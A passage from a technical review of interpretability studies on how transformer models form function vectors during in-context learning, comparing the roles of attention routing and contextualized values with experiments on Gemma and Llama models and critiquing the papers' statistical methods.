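| Capitalize the word | 99% | 55% | 94% |

Each accuracy is based on 100 test inputs, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the losses on the last two tasks are far larger. The exchange happens mainly in the lower half of the layers. In the middle and upper layers, the last token collects the results, largely through the function-vector heads. Bakalova and colleagues call the first step *contextualization* and the second *aggregation*.

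They also replaced either the keys or the queries used in aggregation with vectors from other examples of the same task. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 80% to 81% on the country task in both cases. This result supports their conclusion that the last token does not give more weight to examples whose inputs resemble the test input. They also make the stronger claim that the task information travels only in the values and not in the allocation of attention. But the original and replacement keys came from the same task, so any task information they shared was present in both runs, and the swap could not reveal it.

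Contextualization matters more when some examples are ambiguous, such as "put → put" in the past-tense task. When seven of the ten examples were ambiguous, the full model still reached 95% accuracy, but the circuit without exchange fell from 93% to 56%. Most of its errors were copies of the test input. Exchange between neighbours raised its accuracy to 68%, and a larger set of edges, including some through the separators, raised it to 90%.

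Bakalova and colleagues then changed what the last token reads at one kind of example. They took the new keys and values from prompts in which every example was ambiguous, or every example was clear. Without a swap, accuracy was 90%:

| Examples that receive new keys and values | From all-ambiguous prompts | From all-clear prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The seven ambiguous examples | 90% | 94% |
| The three clear examples | 2% | 46% |

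The 46% is the surprising result. These keys and values came from prompts in which every example demonstrates the past tense, yet using them cut accuracy by almost half. The clear examples must therefore gain something useful when ambiguous examples are present. This could be a key that draws more attention or a value that outweighs the misleading ones. Bakalova and colleagues swapped keys and values together, so their experiment cannot distinguish the two.

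### One function vector per prompt

Wang and colleagues use 20 to 70 heads, depending on the model, to extract a separate function vector $v(p)$ from each prompt $p$, whereas Todd and colleagues average over many prompts.

They first asked how the vector arises from the individual examples. For each example $i$, they let the last token attend only to that example and the test input, and extracted a vector $v_i$ from this restricted run. They then fitted the vector of the whole prompt as a weighted sum,

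$$v(p) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v_i(p),$$

with the same weights $w_i$ for every prompt in a batch. With three or five examples, the fitted vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real ones, and the average $R^2$ was at least 0.875. Injecting the fitted vectors recovered at least 97% of the original accuracy, according to the slides of Wang and colleagues. In a smaller test with 20 examples, recovery in normal runs was between 82% and 112%.

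The good fit was not guaranteed, because a head's output is linear in the values only while the attention weights stay fixed, and these weights depend on the whole prompt. However, much of the fit reflects what all prompts of a task share. When Wang and colleagues paired each prompt with example vectors from a different prompt, the cosine was often 0.80 to 0.85 and $R^2$ 0.70 to 0.80. When they scrambled the directions of the example vectors, both measures fell to nearly zero. So the particular examples in a prompt do contribute to the fit, but less than an $R^2$ of 0.875 suggests.

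The fitted weights change with contextualization. In five-example past-tense prompts where the second and fourth examples are clear, those examples' weights rise from 0.21 and 0.32 to 0.39 and 0.50, while the weight of the ambiguous last example falls from 0.35 to about zero. The weights for ordinary tasks are less reliable because of what looks like a copying error: the paper lists the same five numbers, to four decimals, for the contextualized run of one task and the uncontextualized run of another.

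The effects of routing and values can be non-additive even when the sum over examples is nearly or exactly linear. Each term $w_i v_i$ is the product of a weight, which depends on routing, and a vector, which depends on values. If contextualization changes both, their effects can interact within every term.

### Tasks with ambiguous examples

Wang and colleagues used five ordinary tasks: country to capital, athlete to sport, park to country, present to past tense, and English to French. Each of the other five tasks mixes clear examples with ambiguous ones:

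| Task | Ambiguous example | Clear example | What makes it ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | let → let | make → made | Also fits copying |
| Simplified to traditional Chinese | 堂 → 堂 | 卫 → 衛 | Also fits copying |
| English to Japanese | university → 大学 | onion → 玉ねぎ | Also correct in Chinese |
| English to French | menu → menu | soldier → soldat | Also fits copying |
| Capitalize the word | Jupiter → Jupiter | indigo → Indigo | Also fits copying |

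They aimed for two ambiguous examples for every clear one, so that the examples conflict but still identify the task. The ratio is only approximate in longer prompts, where two of five or three of ten examples are clear. Because attention tends to favour recent examples, they also tested two arrangements of the clear and ambiguous examples for each task and prompt length.

The six models are Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which its developer also trained to follow instructions. Prompts contain three, five or ten examples, which gives 6 × 5 × 3 = 90 configurations for the ordinary tasks. The two arrangements double this to 180 for the ambiguous tasks.

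### Attention moves to the clear examples

Clear examples attract more attention than ambiguous ones even when the examples cannot exchange information. In uncontextualized runs of Gemma 2 2B on the Chinese task, the function-vector heads gave the two clear examples 0.21 and 0.23 of their attention, and the three ambiguous ones 0.12, 0.13 and 0.15. This difference was almost absent in one of the six models.

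The key swaps described earlier suggest that this preference comes from the examples' keys. Giving ambiguous examples the keys of clear ones, or the reverse, removed the preference, but the swaps had no control for the damage that inserting another example's keys might itself cause.

Contextualization then strengthens the preference. In ten-example past-tense prompts with clear examples in positions 3, 6 and 9, the share of the heads' attention on the clear examples rose from 32% to 61%. In the slides, attention on all ten examples also rose, from 86% to 95%. The clear examples' share of that attention rose from 37% to 64%, compared with 30% under an even split. The earliest clear example gained most, from 0.09 to 0.27, even though the usual bias favours recent examples.

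Wang and colleagues summarise how evenly a head spreads its attention with the normalised entropy

$$\hat H = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log n},$$

where $p_i$ is example $i$'s share of the attention on examples. It is 1 if all examples get the same share and 0 if one example gets everything. In Gemma 2 2B, contextualization lowered it from 0.983 to 0.881 on the ten-example past-tense prompts with ambiguous examples.

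On ordinary tasks with ten examples, it stayed above 0.99. On these tasks, contextualization mainly weakened the bias towards recent examples, and the average attention position moved forward by 0.13 to 0.66 places.

A theoretical model in the same paper offers a reason to prefer clear examples. It has one attention head, two possible tasks A and B, and answers of 1 or −1. A network $\psi$ turns each example into a vector, the head averages these vectors with weights $a_i$, and a second network $\phi$ combines the average with the test input:

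$$\hat y = \phi\Big(x_{n+1},\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, \psi(x_i, y_i)\Big)$$

Training penalises long example vectors and a $\phi$ that changes steeply, so the best way to separate the tasks is to map every clear example of A to one vector $u$ and every clear example of B to $-u$. When an ambiguous example is alone in a prompt, the prediction should be halfway between the two tasks, so its vector cannot be $u$ or $-u$. In a prompt that also has clear examples, any weight on the ambiguous example would move the average away from the right vector. The optimal head therefore gives ambiguous examples zero weight whenever a clear one is available.

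This result differs from many theories of in-context learning, in which a head attends to examples whose inputs resemble the test input. The result can account for a preference in the uncontextualized run, though real heads give ambiguous examples far more than zero attention. The model has a single layer, so its examples cannot exchange information before the head attends to them, and so the model cannot explain why contextualization strengthens the preference.

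### The four runs

Better attention does not by itself show that routing improves the function vector, because contextualization also changes the values. Wang and colleagues therefore measured the injection accuracy $F$ of function vectors from all four runs, with 0 for uncontextualized and 1 for contextualized. In $F(1,0)$, for example, the queries and keys are contextualized but the values are not. From the four accuracies they computed Shapley shares for routing and values, and called a component active if its share was at least 0.05, or 5 percentage points of accuracy. The counts for the ambiguous tasks are:

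| Model | Routing only | Values only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 24 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| All ambiguous tasks | 93 | 3 | 53 | 31 |
| All ordinary tasks | 25 | 5 | 12 | 48 |

On ambiguous tasks, routing is active in 146 of 180 configurations and values in 56, but values are active without routing in only 3. On ordinary tasks, 48 of 90 configurations show neither. In the other 42, routing is active in 37 and values in 17. Wang and colleagues conclude that contextualization improves function vectors mainly through routing, and that the contribution of values varies.

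The totals combine models with very different results. Values are active in 22 of 30 ambiguous configurations in Gemma 2 9B, but in only 4 of 60 in the largest Gemma and the largest Llama together. Routing is active in 51 of those 60. This might mean that larger models rely less on changes in values, although the largest Llama also differs from the smaller ones in its training.

The 180 configurations are also not independent tests, because the same model, heads and task recur with different prompt lengths and arrangements. An unusual set of heads in one model could affect up to 30 entries.

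### Do the counts show that routing matters more?

Because the two shares sum to the joint gain with or without interaction, the matching sum is not evidence that the effects of routing and values are additive. The categories don't provide that evidence either. These invented accuracies, in percent, show how different results can fall into the same category:

| Baseline | Routing added | Values added | Full | Routing share | Value share | Interaction | Category |
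|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 10 | 10 | +20 | Both |
| 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 10 | 10 | −20 | Both |
| 40 | 60 | 25 | 45 | 20 | −15 | 0 | Routing only |
| 40 | 60 | 52 | 48 | 8 | 0 | −24 | Routing only |

In the first row, the components work only together, and in the second, either one is enough. The "both" category covers the two rows, so its 53 real configurations could include either pattern.

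In the third row, the new values lower accuracy by 15 points with either routing, yet the row counts as "routing only" because a share of −15 is below the threshold of 5. The paper describes the effects of values as ranging from beneficial to detrimental, so the 124 ambiguous configurations with inactive values may mix harmless values with harmful ones. "Neither" can also include cases where contextualization makes the vector worse. In the fourth row, the new values raise accuracy with the old routing and lower it with the new one, so their share is zero.

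The threshold is also not a test of statistical significance. For example, an accuracy of 50% measured on 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5 points, which equals the threshold. The paper gives no intervals for the counts, so some configurations close to the threshold may be in the wrong category.

Routing has a share of at least 5 points in 146 of 180 configurations and values in only 56, a gap that noise alone is unlikely to explain. In the 93 configurations where only routing is active, the values either contribute little, do harm, or have effects that cancel between the two kinds of routing. None of these is a consistent benefit, so none weakens the claim that routing helps more consistently. But the counts don't show how much of the gain depends on routing and values together.

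The appendix charts plot the four accuracies and four marginal effects for each configuration, so readers can estimate the interaction from the difference between the two bars for routing. Wang and colleagues do not calculate or tabulate it. A table of the four accuracies would let readers separate the first two patterns above and see which values lower accuracy.

### What the injection accuracy leaves out

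Wang and colleagues report each vector's best accuracy over a range of layers and scaling factors. If contextualization doubled a vector's length without changing its direction, half the scaling factor would produce the same injection, so the best accuracy would stay the same as long as both factors were within the search range. The metric therefore depends mainly on the vector's direction, and could miss a change in routing that only strengthens the task signal.

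The best of many noisy accuracies also tends to be too high. This bias cancels in the marginal effects only if it is similar in all four runs. If one run's vector works equally well at many settings and another's works at only one, the first has more chances of a lucky result. Choosing the layer and factor on one set of prompts and measuring accuracy on another would avoid it.

Accuracy can also reach a ceiling. If the uncontextualized vector already does as well as any injected vector can on a task, neither routing nor values can add much. This may explain some of the 48 ordinary configurations in which neither component is active. A ceiling can also make routing and values look redundant, as in the earlier example with probabilities. Wang and colleagues chose the mix of clear and ambiguous examples partly to avoid accuracies near the top or bottom of the scale, but the ordinary tasks have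 no such safeguard.

The joint gain here is an improvement in the function vector, not necessarily in few-shot accuracy. Bakalova and colleagues found that on the country task, contextualization also helps through the representation of the test input. When they removed information about the earlier inputs only from what the last token reads at the test input, accuracy with three examples fell from 79% to 58%. This benefit cannot raise the score in an injection test, because there the model processes the test input without any examples.

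This may help explain why so many ordinary configurations show little effect, although Bakalova and colleagues found that cutting the exchange more than halves accuracy on the country task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on the function-vector framework and on their method of selecting heads. They also note that they tested only short tasks with discrete answers and have no numerical measure of how ambiguous an example is.

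The experiment also does not show that greater attention to the clear examples causes the gain. The attention measurements come from the function-vector heads, but the swaps change the last token's routing at every head, so some of the routing effect could arise in other heads. Swapping the queries and keys only in the function-vector heads would test this directly.

### Does the query depend on the examples or the test input?

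The four runs treat queries and keys as one component. Routing could get the same share whether contextualization improved only the keys or improved both, with neither helping alone. Separating queries from keys would require the eight runs described earlier, and the paper already has a method for swapping them separately.

Wang and colleagues traced what the last token's query depends on. They recorded this query in two kinds of altered prompt and swapped it into normal runs. One kind kept the test input but replaced all the examples with examples of an unrelated task. The other kept the examples and replaced the test input.

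For an ambiguous task shown in the slides, the unaltered vector had an injection accuracy of 52%. A query from a prompt with a different test input lowered this to 39%, and one from a prompt with unrelated examples lowered it to 19%. The query from the prompt with a different test input mostly reduced the total attention on examples, from 94% to 77%. The query from the prompt with unrelated examples also reduced this total, to 82%, but its main effect was to move attention from clear examples to ambiguous ones.

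Most ambiguous tasks followed this pattern, but capitalization was an exception. In that task, changing the test input did more than changing the examples to disturb the preference for clear examples and lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues infer that the test input helps resolve the ambiguity. It may do so because a lowercase test input looks like the lowercase inputs of the clear examples, such as "indigo", and unlike the capitalized inputs of the ambiguous ones, such as "Jupiter".

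They also use the exception, the capitalization task, to answer the objection that replacing all the examples might do more damage than replacing the test input simply because it changes many more tokens. If the number of tokens were decisive, the examples should matter more in that task too. The exception shows that the number of tokens does not always determine the result, but it could still contribute on the other tasks. A better control would be to replace the examples with different examples of the same task, which changes as many tokens without changing the task.

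Ordinary tasks showed no common pattern. The query depended more on the test input in the country task and more on the examples in the past-tense task. In some configurations, altering either one had no clear effect, which suggests that either could supply enough information on its own.

A query can depend on the examples without specifying the task they demonstrate. In an exploratory experiment on Gemma 2 2B, Wang and colleagues took queries from prompts whose examples paired each input with itself, paired each output with itself, or reversed the pairs. On most tasks, the resulting function vectors had accuracy within a few points of the original. A query from a prompt with pairs like "make → make" could thus still help extract a good past-tense vector. Wang and colleagues suggest that the examples only need to move the query into a suitable region of its space. The keys and values in the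 target run still come from the right task, so they can supply the details the query lacks.

These query swaps show what information affects the query in a contextualized run. They don't measure how much of the joint gain comes from the query, because the altered prompts differ from the uncontextualized run, in which the prompt has the right examples and test input and the last token can still attend to both. Swapping only the query between the contextualized and uncontextualized runs would measure its contribution.

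### How contextualization changes the values

To see what contextualizing the values does, Wang and colleagues kept the contextualized routing and compared the vectors produced by uncontextualized and contextualized values, averaging each over all prompts of a task. The cosine similarity between the two averages ranged from about 0.75 to 0.98 (angles of about 41 to 11 degrees). On ordinary tasks, the similarity was usually above 0.9 with three examples and fell as the number of examples grew, as one would expect if more information passes between examples in longer prompts.

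For the ambiguous tasks, they also built two reference vectors, one from prompts with only ambiguous examples and one from prompts with only clear examples. These two vectors were similar to each other, with a cosine similarity typically well above 0.6. Contextualized values tended to move the function vector closer to both, and more consistently towards the one from clear examples.

The direction of this movement suggests an improvement, yet the injection results show that contextualized values sometimes do harm. The averages may hide prompts whose vectors move in other directions, and a small change in direction can matter more for accuracy than a large one. The comparison also covers only contextualized routing, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding the new values to the old routing. Wang and colleagues consider these trends consistent with the injection results but insufficient to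 explain them, and they leave open when a change in values helps or hurts.
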